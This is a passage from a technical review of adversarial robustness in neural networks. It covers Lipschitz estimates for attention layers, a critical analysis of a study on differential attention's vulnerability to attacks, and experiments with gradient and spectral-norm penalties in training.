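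The same paper extends CLEVER to twice-differentiable networks. Let $\gamma$ be the logit difference at the input, $b$ its gradient norm there, and $a$ the largest spectral norm of its matrix of second derivatives anywhere in the ball. A perturbation of length $r$ leaves a logit difference of at least $\gamma-br-\tfrac12ar^2$, which stays positive as long as

$$r<\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a}.$$

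The earlier logit difference $2-50t^2$ has $b=0$, $a=100$ and $\gamma=2$, so the formula gives 0.2. This is exactly the distance at which the prediction flips, whereas the best first-order certificate was about 0.14. In practice, $a$ is again estimated from samples using extreme value theory, so the result is still not a bound. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher than the first-order score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random.

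### Attention on real text

Castin and colleagues made the first detailed measurements of how the Lipschitz constant of attention depends on sequence length. They used two 12-layer language models, BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). They cut 10 non-overlapping sequences of each even length from 2 to 100 tokens out of *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. They ran each sequence through the model, recorded the input to a chosen attention layer, and used power iteration to estimate the layer's pointwise Lipschitz constant at that input.

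In BERT, with or without a causal mask, the constant grew roughly as $N^{1/4}$, where $N$ is the sequence length in tokens. That rate gives a 2.7-fold increase from 2 to 100 tokens, compared with 7.1-fold at the proven worst-case rate of $\sqrt N$. A randomly initialised GPT-2 behaved the same way.

To test whether the layers could reach the worst-case rate, they built inputs like those in their lower-bound proof directly in each layer's input space. On these inputs, the local Lipschitz constant grew as $\sqrt N$. For BERT, the longest constructed token was about as long as a typical token from real text. For the random GPT-2, growth was slower at smaller scales, so they had to scale the longest constructed token to a length of 100, compared with about 28 for real tokens.

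Unlike adversarial examples in the usual sense, the constructed inputs need not come from any text. In one of the two constructions, the vectors of all but one of the tokens are exactly half the remaining token's vector, and LayerNorm without a learned shift could never output both. The experiment therefore shows that the layer in isolation can reach the proven rate, but not that an attacker who controls the text can make it do so.

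Pretrained GPT-2 was an exception, where growth could be faster than $\sqrt N$. Castin and colleagues trace this to its learned position encoding, which makes token size depend on sequence length even after LayerNorm. Their theorem holds for a fixed token size, so this result doesn't contradict it.

The appendix describes power iteration without the final square root, which would give the square of the constant and double all these exponents. The experiments probably included the root, because otherwise the true rate on the constructed inputs would be only $N^{1/4}$, well below what the theory predicts for such inputs.

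### Newer language models

Jaca and colleagues repeated this kind of measurement on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using 50 rounds of power iteration. The spectral norm of the attention Jacobian was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly as $\sqrt N$, not as the fourth root of $N$. They found qualitatively the same behaviour in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Both models are small by current standards.

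The difference between the two rates matters for long contexts, since going from 100 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the constant by 3.2 at the fourth-root rate and by 10 at the square-root rate. Jaca and colleagues attribute the faster growth to the way attention multiplies token vectors with each other. Another possible cause is a token that draws a fixed share of the attention from most of the others, as in the worst case for long sequences. The models also differ from BERT in training and position encoding, so the cause is still uncertain.

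A norm above 1 does not mean that the network as a whole amplifies a perturbation, because the measurement leaves out the residual connection and starts after normalisation, which shrinks perturbations of large tokens.

Jaca and colleagues followed small perturbations of a single token through complete layers. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle, their size was almost exactly proportional to the initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, so the first-order approximation works well there. The approximation failed for very small perturbations because of rounding in 16-bit arithmetic.

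An attacker could do much better than these perturbations by choosing the worst direction. The gap may widen with depth. Jaca and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fernando and Guitchounts, who found that large language models funnel perturbations into fewer and fewer directions from layer to layer. As fewer directions survive, a smaller share of a random perturbation lies along them.

### Changes during training

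Much less is known about how the constant changes as a model learns, and Luo and colleagues call it an open problem. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) tracked lower bounds at several points in training for a vision transformer, using 50,000 ImageNet images, and for a ResNet-50, using 200,000. One obstacle is the computation required, since estimating the bound for the ResNet-50 at a single point took almost as much computation as the entire training run.

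Upper bounds in that study were tens of orders of magnitude higher than the lower bounds. The paper argues that the lower bounds better reflect how the network behaves. That is plausible for ordinary images, but an attacker looks for inputs near the data where the slope is unusually steep, and a sample of ordinary images can miss those inputs.

Theory so far describes the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues review a model of stochastic gradient descent in feed-forward networks in which noise from small training batches keeps increasing the product of the layers' weight norms, even near convergence. Noisier labels lead to a lower product. But this product is a loose bound, so it can rise without the network becoming more sensitive.

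The closest evidence for attention is Emadi's measurement of the softmax term during training, but it doesn't include changes in the weight matrices or token sizes.

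## A controlled comparison of standard and differential attention

Sensitivity measures are useful for security only if models with higher values are easier to attack. Comparing unrelated models doesn't show whether they are, because the models also differ in training data, size and much else. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, compared pairs of image models that differ mainly in whether they use standard or differential attention. They attacked both models in each pair and estimated the sensitivity of each model's attention layers.

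### Subtracting one attention map from another

*Differential Transformer* (2024) introduced differential attention because language models spend much of their attention on irrelevant text. Each head splits its queries and keys into two sets, which produce two attention maps, $A_1$ and $A_2$. The maps share one set of values $V$, and the head's output is

$$(A_1-\lambda A_2)\,V,$$

where $\lambda$ is a learned number. Noise-cancelling headphones work in a similar way. If both maps give unwanted weight to the same background tokens, the subtraction removes it. For example, take a row of $A_1$ with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the same row of $A_2$ with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With $\lambda=0.8$, the difference is 0.2, 0 and 0, so only the first token still has any weight.

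The paper reports that a differential transformer needs about 65% of the parameters or training text of a standard one to predict text equally well.

The weights in a row sum to $1-\lambda$ instead of 1, and some of them can be negative. The original design normalises each head's output after the subtraction and multiplies it by one minus the initial value of $\lambda$. That initial value is 0.2 in the first layer and approaches 0.8 in deep layers. Takahashi and colleagues start every layer at 0.8, which they describe as the default, although *Differential Transformer* tested that constant value only as an alternative.

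### How the two gradients combine

Pick one entry of the attention map, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of that entry in $A_1$ and $A_2$ with respect to the input. The gradient of the entry in the combined map is $g_1-\lambda g_2$. Expanding its squared length gives

$$\|g_1-\lambda g_2\|^2=\|g_1\|^2+\lambda^2\|g_2\|^2-2\lambda\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g_1$ and $g_2$. With $\rho=\|g_2\|/\|g_1\|$, the gradient norm of the combined map is that of $A_1$ multiplied by

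$$\sqrt{1+\lambda^2\rho^2-2\lambda\rho\cos\theta}.$$

If the two gradients have equal norms and $\lambda=0.8$, the factor depends only on the angle:

| Gradients | $\cos\theta$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1 | 0.2 |
| About 66 degrees apart | 0.4 | 1 |
| Perpendicular | 0 | 1.28 |
| Opposed | −1 | 1.8 |

The factor is above 1 whenever $\cos\theta$ is below $\lambda\rho/2$, which is 0.4 here, so even perpendicular or slightly aligned gradients increase the norm. The increase doesn't require $\cos\theta<0$, the case that Takahashi and colleagues call negative gradient alignment and argue makes differential attention fragile. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, so one would expect a factor of about 1.28 even if training did nothing to make the gradients oppose each other.

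For a whole attention map, the gradients become Jacobians. The identity still holds for the Frobenius norm, but not for the spectral norm, which measures the effect of the worst perturbation. Suppose $A_1$ is locally sensitive only to the first input value and $A_2$ only to the second, each with strength 1 and in different outputs. The combined Jacobian then has a Frobenius norm of 1.28, but its spectral norm is still 1.

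The factor also compares the combined map with $A_1$, not with the attention map of an ordinary transformer. Comparing it with the ordinary map requires multiplying by $\gamma$, the gradient norm of $A_1$ divided by that of the standard map. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the product is only 0.9 even when the gradients are fully opposed. Takahashi and colleagues include $\gamma$ in their formula but report no measurements of it. There is no particular reason to expect $\gamma$ to be 1, since $A_1$ comes from a different trained model and uses only part of each head's queries and keys.

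They also state that an attacker can control $\theta$ and $\rho$. But both gradients are fixed at a given input, so the attacker can change the angle only by moving to another input. There may not be an input with the required angle within the attack budget.

The theory covers the attention maps but not the values they multiply. Suppose $A_1$ puts all of a row's weight on one token and $A_2$ puts all of it on another. Both rows can then be almost insensitive to small changes. The output is the first token's value minus 0.8 times the second's, so an attacker who moves the two values by one unit each in opposite directions changes it by 1.8. With fixed weights, a standard head's output could change by at most 1. If both rows put all their weight on the same token, the change is only 0.2. Subtraction can therefore raise or lower a head's sensitivity even when neither map's weights move.

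### Whether training has to oppose the gradients

Takahashi and colleagues argue that negative alignment is inherent in the design. They say that subtraction sharpens attention only if the two maps weight the same regions with opposite intensities, and that training therefore pushes their gradients in opposite directions. The claim about gradients doesn't follow, because two maps can change in the same way or in opposite ways when the input moves, whether their weights at that input are identical or very different.

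The premise is doubtful too. In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained a differential language model and compared its two attention maps head by head. The maps were broadly similar and differed most on the 5% of tokens with the highest attention scores. This fits the idea that subtraction removes a shared background and keeps what is different about the important tokens. Kong and colleagues didn't measure the maps' gradients, so their result doesn't rule out opposed gradients, but it shows that the maps don't need opposite intensities over most of the text.

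A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the combined map by $J_1\delta-\lambda J_2\delta$, where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the Jacobians of the two maps. Noise therefore cancels only if $J_1\delta$ and $J_2\delta$ are at least partly aligned. *Contrastive Attention Mitigates Spectral Bias in Spiking Transformers* (2026) assumes this alignment when it treats the noise as common to both maps and argues that subtraction improves the signal-to-noise ratio. Takahashi and colleagues describe noise cancellation as independent of gradient alignment, but for small perturbations both effects come from the same cross term. Subtraction can suppress random noise that shifts both maps in similar directions and still amplify a perturbation that an attacker chooses to shift them in opposite directions.

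Even the aligned case protects less than a factor of 0.2 suggests. If $A_2$ equals $A_1$ at every input, the output and its sensitivity both shrink to a fifth, so the relative sensitivity is unchanged, as with rescaled logits. Normalising the output then scales both back up. Takahashi and colleagues leave this normalisation out of their analysis.

### Errors in the Lipschitz and depth arguments

To connect gradients to robustness, Takahashi and colleagues define a local Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio of the change in the map to the change in the input, over all perturbations of a given input. They state in Lemma 2 that differential attention's constant divided by standard attention's is at most the ratio of their gradient norms.

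The proof assumes that the local Lipschitz constant is at most the gradient norm at the input. In fact, the constant is at least the gradient norm, and it can be far larger, as the earlier three-token example showed.

Correcting the assumption wouldn't make the proof of Lemma 2 valid, because the proof also divides one upper bound by another. Suppose both constants are at most 3, and their true values are 2 for differential attention and 1 for standard attention. The ratio of the bounds is 1, but the true ratio is 2. Even a valid upper bound on the ratio couldn't show that differential attention is more sensitive, since it would only limit how much more sensitive differential attention could be. The appendix uses Lemma 2 to compare certified radii, so that result isn't proved either.

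The paper also predicts that differential attention is more fragile than standard attention in shallow networks and more robust in deep ones. This prediction comes from a model in which each standard layer multiplies a perturbation by at most $L_{\text{base}}$ and each differential layer by at most $\alpha L_{\text{DA}}$, where $\alpha < 1$ represents noise cancellation. But $L_{\text{DA}}$ is already the Lipschitz constant of the layer after subtraction. Some perturbations are multiplied by factors arbitrarily close to $L_{\text{DA}}$, so the smaller bound can't hold for every perturbation. It might describe average noise, but an attacker looks for the perturbations that the layer amplifies most.

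The crossover doesn't follow even if one accepts $\alpha$. Takahashi and colleagues define the crossover depth $D^*$ by

$$(\alpha L_{\text{DA}})^{D^*}=(L_{\text{base}})^{D^*}.$$

Two different positive numbers raised to the same power are equal only when the power is zero. If $L_{\text{base}}=1.5$, $L_{\text{DA}}=2$ and $\alpha=0.7$, the comparison is between $1.4^D$ for differential attention and $1.5^D$ for standard attention, so differential attention has the lower bound at every depth of one layer or more. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 instead, it has the higher bound at all those depths. The bounds could cross only if $\alpha$ or the constants changed with depth, and the paper gives no theory of how they would.

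### The models and the attacks

The experiments don't depend on these proofs. For the small models, Takahashi and colleagues trained a vision transformer (ViT) and a version with differential attention (DiffViT) from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The models had 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers, with one as the default. They trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 300 on CIFAR-100. They also trained four-layer versions on Tiny ImageNet.

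For larger models, Takahashi and colleagues used a pair that Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) had already trained for *DiffCLIP*. CLIP maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the class description with the closest vector. DiffCLIP replaces every attention layer in the image and text encoders with differential attention, which adds about 0.003% more parameters. Hammoud and Ghanem trained both versions with the same settings on 7.9 million image-text pairs. Without training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP classifies 31.8% of ImageNet images correctly and DiffCLIP 33.8%. Takahashi and colleagues attacked both models on ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 categories.

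They used PGD and AutoAttack with a max-norm budget, the Carlini–Wagner attack with Euclidean distances, and patch attacks. In the patch attacks, PGD could change only the pixels in a small, randomly placed square, but could set them to any values. Against the CLIP models, the attacks pushed the image's vector away from the vector of its class description.

An attack counts as successful if it changes the model's prediction. This includes attacks on images that the model already classifies wrongly, which for DiffCLIP are about two thirds of ImageNet. The attack success rate is therefore not one minus robust accuracy, and it can be high because many predictions were uncertain before the attack.

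### Results for shallow models

With one layer, DiffViT had a higher attack success rate than ViT under both PGD perturbations and patches, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. DiffCLIP was also more vulnerable than CLIP on COCO at every perturbation budget and patch size. On ImageNet, DiffCLIP was only slightly more vulnerable to ordinary perturbations. The difference under patch attacks was also small, and the paper's wording is unclear about which model did better.

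Takahashi and colleagues also varied the initial value of $\lambda$ in a one-layer DiffViT on CIFAR-10. The attack budget was $1/255$.

| Initial $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.1% | 41% |
| 0.7 | not given | 68% |
| 0.8 | 87.0% | 85% |
| 0.85 | not given | 75% |
| 0.9 | 85.2% | 50% |
| 0.95 | not given | 42% |

They read the rise up to $\lambda=0.8$ as support for their theory and suggest that excessive subtraction explains the fall after it. If the two gradients stay the same, the gradient identity can't produce this pattern, because the length of $g_1-\lambda g_2$ is a convex function of $\lambda$ and so can't rise and then fall. For directly opposed gradients of unit length, it keeps rising, from 1.5 at $\lambda=0.5$ to 1.95 at $\lambda=0.95$. So something else must have changed between these models, such as the angle between the gradients,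 their sizes or the margins. Training also updates $\lambda$, and the table doesn't include its final values.

The effect is also surprisingly large. Initializing $\lambda$ at 0.5 instead of 0.8 halved the attack success rate and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, achieved about the same reduction with a training budget of $1/255$, from 85% to 43%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 74%. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs with the same settings, so it's hard to know how much of the peak at 0.8 comes from $\lambda$.

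Adversarial training with the smallest budget, $0.25/255$, raised clean accuracy from 87% to 95% and lowered the success rate of attacks at that budget from 33% to 25%. But at $1/255$ the success rate rose from 85% to 88%. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so the eight-point gain suggests that the ordinary DiffViT hadn't reached the accuracy its architecture can achieve. Its attack success rate may therefore partly reflect incomplete training.

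The Tiny ImageNet results cover several budgets for both models:

| PGD attack | DiffViT | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Budget $0.5/255$ | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| Budget $1/255$ | 28.2% | 23.1% |
| Budget $2/255$ | 38.7% | 38.6% |
| Budget $4/255$ | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| Patch of width 2 | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| Patch of width 4 | 45.6% | 40.7% |
| Patch of width 8 | 64.7% | 61.4% |

DiffViT is three to five percentage points more vulnerable than ViT to patches and to perturbations at the two smallest budgets. The models are equally vulnerable at $2/255$, and ViT is slightly more vulnerable at $4/255$.

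DiffViT's full disadvantage is already present at $0.5/255$. As the budget grows from there to $4/255$, ViT loses another 46% of its predictions and DiffViT only 40%. These results fit better with DiffViT having more images very close to a decision boundary than with it being steeper everywhere, which we would expect to widen the gap at first. Those images could be close to a boundary because their margins are small or because the slope is steep around them specifically. The paper reports neither margins nor gradients of the logits, so we can't tell which.

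### Measured sensitivity and negative alignment

Takahashi and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constant of each attention layer by adding uniform random noise of up to $8/255$ to the image and recording the change in the attention map. The estimates were higher for DiffViT than for ViT, and for DiffCLIP than for CLIP. They were highest in layers with a large $\lambda$, and later layers were often less sensitive than earlier ones.

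These estimates use random noise, so they can badly underestimate the response to a chosen perturbation and even rank two models wrongly. Scale is also a problem, as with the logits. A standard attention row always sums to 1, while a differential row sums to $1-\lambda$, and later layers can rescale the result. A higher value for the map therefore doesn't necessarily mean a higher value for the logits.

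To check for negative alignment, they computed the cosine between the gradients of $A_1$ and $A_2$ at perturbed inputs and counted how often it was negative. In the one-layer CIFAR models, most cosines were negative. In DiffCLIP, negative cosines were most frequent in the first layer but also occurred in deeper layers.

The average cosine would have been more informative than this count, which shows that opposition is common but not how strong it is. For a CIFAR image with 3,072 values, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in size and is negative half the time. With equal gradient norms and $\lambda=0.8$, a cosine of −0.02 gives an amplification factor of 1.29, compared with 1.28 for perpendicular gradients. If every cosine were −0.02, the frequency of negative alignment would be 100%, but the extra amplification would be less than 1%.

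### Deeper models become harder to attack while the estimates rise

The paper's results for different depths are the most interesting for judging the measures. At a budget of $1/255$ on CIFAR, one-layer DiffViTs had the highest attack success rate under both PGD and AutoAttack. The rate fell as Takahashi and colleagues added layers, until DiffViT was more robust than ViT. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed larger perturbations to succeed every time against deeper DiffViTs. At $4/255$, the attacks succeeded on most images for both architectures, and DiffViT's advantage disappeared.

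The average Lipschitz estimate per layer rose over the same range of depths. Ranking the DiffViTs by this measure would have identified the deepest as the most fragile, although it was the hardest to attack at the small budget.

Several differences between the two measurements could explain this. The estimate averages over the attention layers, while the attack acts on the whole network, including the residual connections and feed-forward layers. Multiplying the layers' values wouldn't fix this, because a product of layer constants can far exceed the network's constant. The noise was also random and up to eight times as large as the attack budget. The deeper models may also have larger margins.

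Gradient masking seems a less likely explanation. If the deeper models' gradients were just too poor to guide PGD, the Square Attack in AutoAttack, which doesn't use gradients, should have succeeded more often. Masking is still possible, because a random search with a fixed number of queries can also miss adversarial examples.

Takahashi and colleagues attribute the robustness of deep DiffViTs to noise cancellation that builds up over the layers. The lower estimates in later layers partly support this, but the rise in the average estimate is evidence against it. A direct test would follow an adversarial perturbation through a deep DiffViT and a deep ViT and compare its size after each layer. The Tiny ImageNet models all have four layers, so they can't show whether depth matters. At $1/255$, DiffViT was more vulnerable than ViT on Tiny ImageNet, unlike the deep DiffViTs on CIFAR, which had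 an advantage at small budgets.

### How far the comparison supports the explanation

There is fairly good evidence, from several datasets and both PGD and patch attacks, that shallow image models with differential attention are easier to attack at small budgets. Takahashi and colleagues also repeated PGD from three random starting points per image. Success rates rose for all models, as expected with a stronger attack, but the order of the models and the trend with depth stayed the same, so an unlucky starting point doesn't explain the difference.

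The evidence that negative alignment causes the difference is much weaker. In the shallow models, higher noise estimates, frequent negative cosines and higher attack success occur together, but no experiment changes the alignment while keeping the rest of the model fixed. One could test this by penalizing negative cosines during training and checking whether the attack success rate falls.

*PatchGuard (2025)* offers another possible explanation. It groups brain-scan images by how many tokens each token attends to in the last layer of a vision transformer, and finds that PGD does more damage when attention is concentrated on few tokens. If differential attention concentrates attention, as its inventors intended, that alone might make it more fragile. But Kong and colleagues found that their differential language model spread its attention more widely than a standard one in most layers, with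 many negative weights. Nobody seems to have checked whether DiffViT concentrates its attention or spreads it.

Subtracting attention can also make a model harder to attack. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) subtract a model's attention to function words, such as "the" and "of", from its attention between text and image. They report that attack success on image-text retrieval fell by an average of 18%, 13% and 53% on three models, while performance fell by at most 0.6%. Their method removes a specific source of vulnerability, whereas differential attention can learn any second map under standard training. The choice of what to subtract may therefore matter more for robustness than subtraction itself.

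Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes the attention map is locally linear and ignores interactions with other layers. They varied only the initial value of $\lambda$ and didn't study how it changes in training. They also didn't test natural changes such as new image styles or physical noise, and differential attention seems to help with some of these. Hammoud and Ghanem found that DiffCLIP had higher average accuracy than CLIP on versions of ImageNet with sketches, artistic renderings and unusually hard photographs. The same change to attention can therefore help with natural shifts while making a model more vulnerable to an attacker.

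Takahashi and colleagues published this work at ICLR in 2026, and no one appears to have published a reply or a replication. Meanwhile, the architecture has changed. *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removes the normalisation after the subtraction because it caused very large gradients in training. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens with uncorrelated values, the normalisation multiplies its output by about 90. The new version also replaces the shared $\lambda$ with a separate value for each token and head, which the model computes from the input and keeps between 0 and 1. Because $\lambda$ now depends on the input, an attacker can change it too, and the gradient gains a term that the identity above, which assumes a fixed $\lambda$, does not include.

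## Training experiments that lower the measures

Researchers have added a gradient norm or a Lipschitz bound to the training loss and attacked the resulting models, to test whether small gradients make a model hard to attack or are a by-product of whatever does. Such a penalty can also change the margins, the curvature of the loss or the clean accuracy, so a gain in robust accuracy doesn't prove that lowering the measure caused it.

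### Gradient norms after adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model on images attacked with PGD, without an explicit gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, used 10,000 ImageNet images to compare the loss gradients of public models with and without adversarial training. They summed the gradient's absolute values, which is the dual norm for a max-norm attack. The AutoAttack budget was $4/255$.

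| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Mean gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.4% | 0% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 84.8% | 0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 86.1% | 0% | 2,408 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.5% | 59.6% | 34 |

Swin is an image transformer that computes attention within local windows of patches. After adversarial training, its gradient norm is about 100 times smaller in the base size (B) and about 70 times smaller in the large size (L). Among the three robust models, those with lower norms have higher robust accuracy. The three ordinary models show no such relationship because AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of all of them to zero.

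The norm also varies between images. For the robust Swin-B, it averages 11 on images where ten-step PGD failed and 76 where it succeeded. Some of this difference probably comes from the margins, since the loss gradient shrinks as the model grows more confident. In an extreme case, the ordinary ResNet-50, PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, where the norm averaged only 0.03. AutoAttack succeeded on those images too, so the tiny gradients had stopped PGD without making the model robust on them.

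### Penalising the gradient directly

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a Swin-B on unmodified images only, with the loss

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy, $\epsilon=4/255$ and $\sigma=0.225$. The model's preprocessing divides pixel values by $\sigma$, so a pixel change of $\epsilon$ becomes a change of $\epsilon/\sigma$ at the network's input. By the first-order rule, $\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ is therefore the amount by which an attacker could raise the loss if the loss were linear. With both weights equal to 1, the formula would be a linear approximation to adversarial training.

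To minimise the penalty, training needs to know how the input gradient changes with each weight $\theta$. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to input value $i$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_i |g_i| = \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial\theta}.$$

Double backpropagation, which Drucker and Le Cun published in 1992, computes this sum without building the matrix of second derivatives. One backward pass computes the input gradient, and a second backpropagates through the first as if it were part of the network. Training this way took 1.85 seconds per batch, compared with 0.75 for ordinary training and 2.94 for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

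The three models started from the same kind of pretrained checkpoint and gave these results under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | $1/255$ | $2/255$ | $4/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalised model was trained without any attacked images, yet it came within 5 percentage points of the best adversarial training method for ImageNet at the time. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the cross-entropy's weight to 0.6 raised accuracy at $4/255$ by another 0.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

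Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack and doubling the iterations of its other attacks barely increased their success. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained model also damaged the penalised model less than perturbations made for the penalised model itself.

### Why smooth activations matter

Earlier groups had tried similar penalties on ImageNet without coming close to the results of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the ReLU units in those groups' networks were the cause. A unit with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ has slope $w$ with respect to $x$ when it is on and zero when it is off. A small change in $b$ doesn't affect the slope unless it switches the unit on or off, so gradient descent on the size of the slope can't adjust $b$. The slope of a smooth unit such as GELU or SiLU changes gradually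 with $b$, which lets gradient descent on the penalty adjust $b$.

To test this, they replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50. This reduced its accuracy to zero, so they retrained the network for three epochs before comparing the two training methods over 50 epochs. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at $4/255$.

| Training | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
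| Gradient penalty | 16.9% / 6.8% | 60.3% / 30.0% | 61.8% / 30.6% |
| Adversarial | 59.5% / 31.6% | 59.3% / 32.6% | 60.6% / 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. Modern vision transformers already use smooth activations, which may be why the penalty worked so well on Swin. Even networks with smooth activations collapsed if the optimiser's learning rate started too high or didn't adapt to each weight, so ReLU may not be the only reason earlier attempts failed.

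Later work suggests that an activation can be too smooth. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that robustness is highest when the activation's largest second derivative is between about 4 and 10, and lower outside that range. That derivative's maximum is about 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU, so both are smoother than this optimum. The paper builds on findings about adversarial training, so the best range for a gradient penalty may be different.

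Other researchers have changed what the penalty acts on. *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* penalises only the high-frequency part of the input gradient, which varies rapidly from pixel to pixel. This more than doubled robustness to PGD on CIFAR-10, but in a ResNet-18, which is a small convolutional network rather than a transformer. *DREG* (2026) replaces the input gradient with a sum over layers of the norms of the weight matrix's rows, each multiplied by the slope of the corresponding activation. This makes it more like the attention penalties below, which also act on parts of a network.

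### Equal gradients but unequal robustness

The gradient at the clean image can't explain the remaining gap to adversarial training. On 3,200 ImageNet images, the mean Euclidean gradient norm was 0.31 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained Swin-B, and 28.7 for the ordinary one. The two robust models also had nearly the same curvature at the clean images.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images step by step towards their adversarial versions and measured the gradient along the way. It grew in both the penalised and the adversarially trained model, but faster in the penalised one. A local constant over a ball captures this growth, which a pointwise constant at the clean image misses. The faster growth also fits the results at different attack budgets. The gap to adversarial training is only 0.4 points at $1/255$ but 4.5 points at $4/255$, where the attacker can move further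 from the image at which training had flattened the loss. When the researchers instead applied the penalty to attacked images, starting from the adversarially trained model, accuracy under AutoAttack reached 56.5%.

The penalty also lowered the largest curvature of the loss, averaged over images, from roughly a million to 0.79. A small gradient at the image protects little if the gradient grows quickly nearby, so the lower curvature was probably essential. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute 92% of the best robust accuracy to the small gradient norm. Their experiment shows only that penalising the norm can achieve that much.

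They also tried changing the gradient's direction without penalising its size. In robust models, the gradient is strongest along the edges of objects, whereas in ordinary models it looks like noise. A penalty that aligned the gradient of a class logit with the image's edges gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% under AutoAttack at $4/255$. They take this as evidence that alignment causes robustness, but they don't report the norm of this model's gradients, which may also have fallen. When the penalty aligned only the gradient's absolute values with the edges, the gradient came to flip sign from pixel to pixel, and the model did not become robust.

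### Penalising the attention weights

Computing the gradient of the whole model is expensive, and it gives attention no special role. Hu and colleagues instead penalise the three weight matrices that appear in their Lipschitz bound for attention. SpecFormer minimises

$$L + \lambda\sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\Big(\|W_Q\|^2+\|W_K\|^2+\|W_V\|^2\Big).$$

One round of power iteration per training step estimates each spectral norm, and training takes about 1.5 times as long as usual. They fine-tuned several pretrained image transformers and attacked them at $2/255$ with two-step PGD and with FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. They also ran AutoAttack on the larger models, apparently at the same budget. The results for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, are:

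| Data | Model | Clean | Two-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SpecFormer | 96.5% | 52.9% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 78.2% | 14.1% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SpecFormer | 85.7% | 27.5% | 6.6% |

A 21-point gain in accuracy under two-step PGD on CIFAR-10 shrank to little more than one point under AutoAttack. For ConViT-S, a transformer with some convolution-like attention, the CIFAR-10 gain was 19 points under PGD, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 22.6% to 21.0%. The largest gain under AutoAttack was on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, where ConViT-S's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 21.4%.

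Some of these gains come from higher clean accuracy, since a model that classifies more images correctly has more correct predictions that can survive an attack. On CIFAR-100, 7.6% of the ordinary ViT-B's correct predictions stay correct under AutoAttack, compared with 7.7% of SpecFormer's. The penalty seems to have improved ordinary learning on this dataset with almost no effect on robustness.

The effect of the penalty's strength is also hard to reconcile with the theory. For a small ViT on CIFAR-10, accuracy under two-step PGD was 36.1% with all three coefficients set to $10^{-4}$ and 32.6% with them set to $10^{-3}$. Penalising only the value matrix did as well as penalising all three. Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack by half a point on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by more than three points on CIFAR-100.

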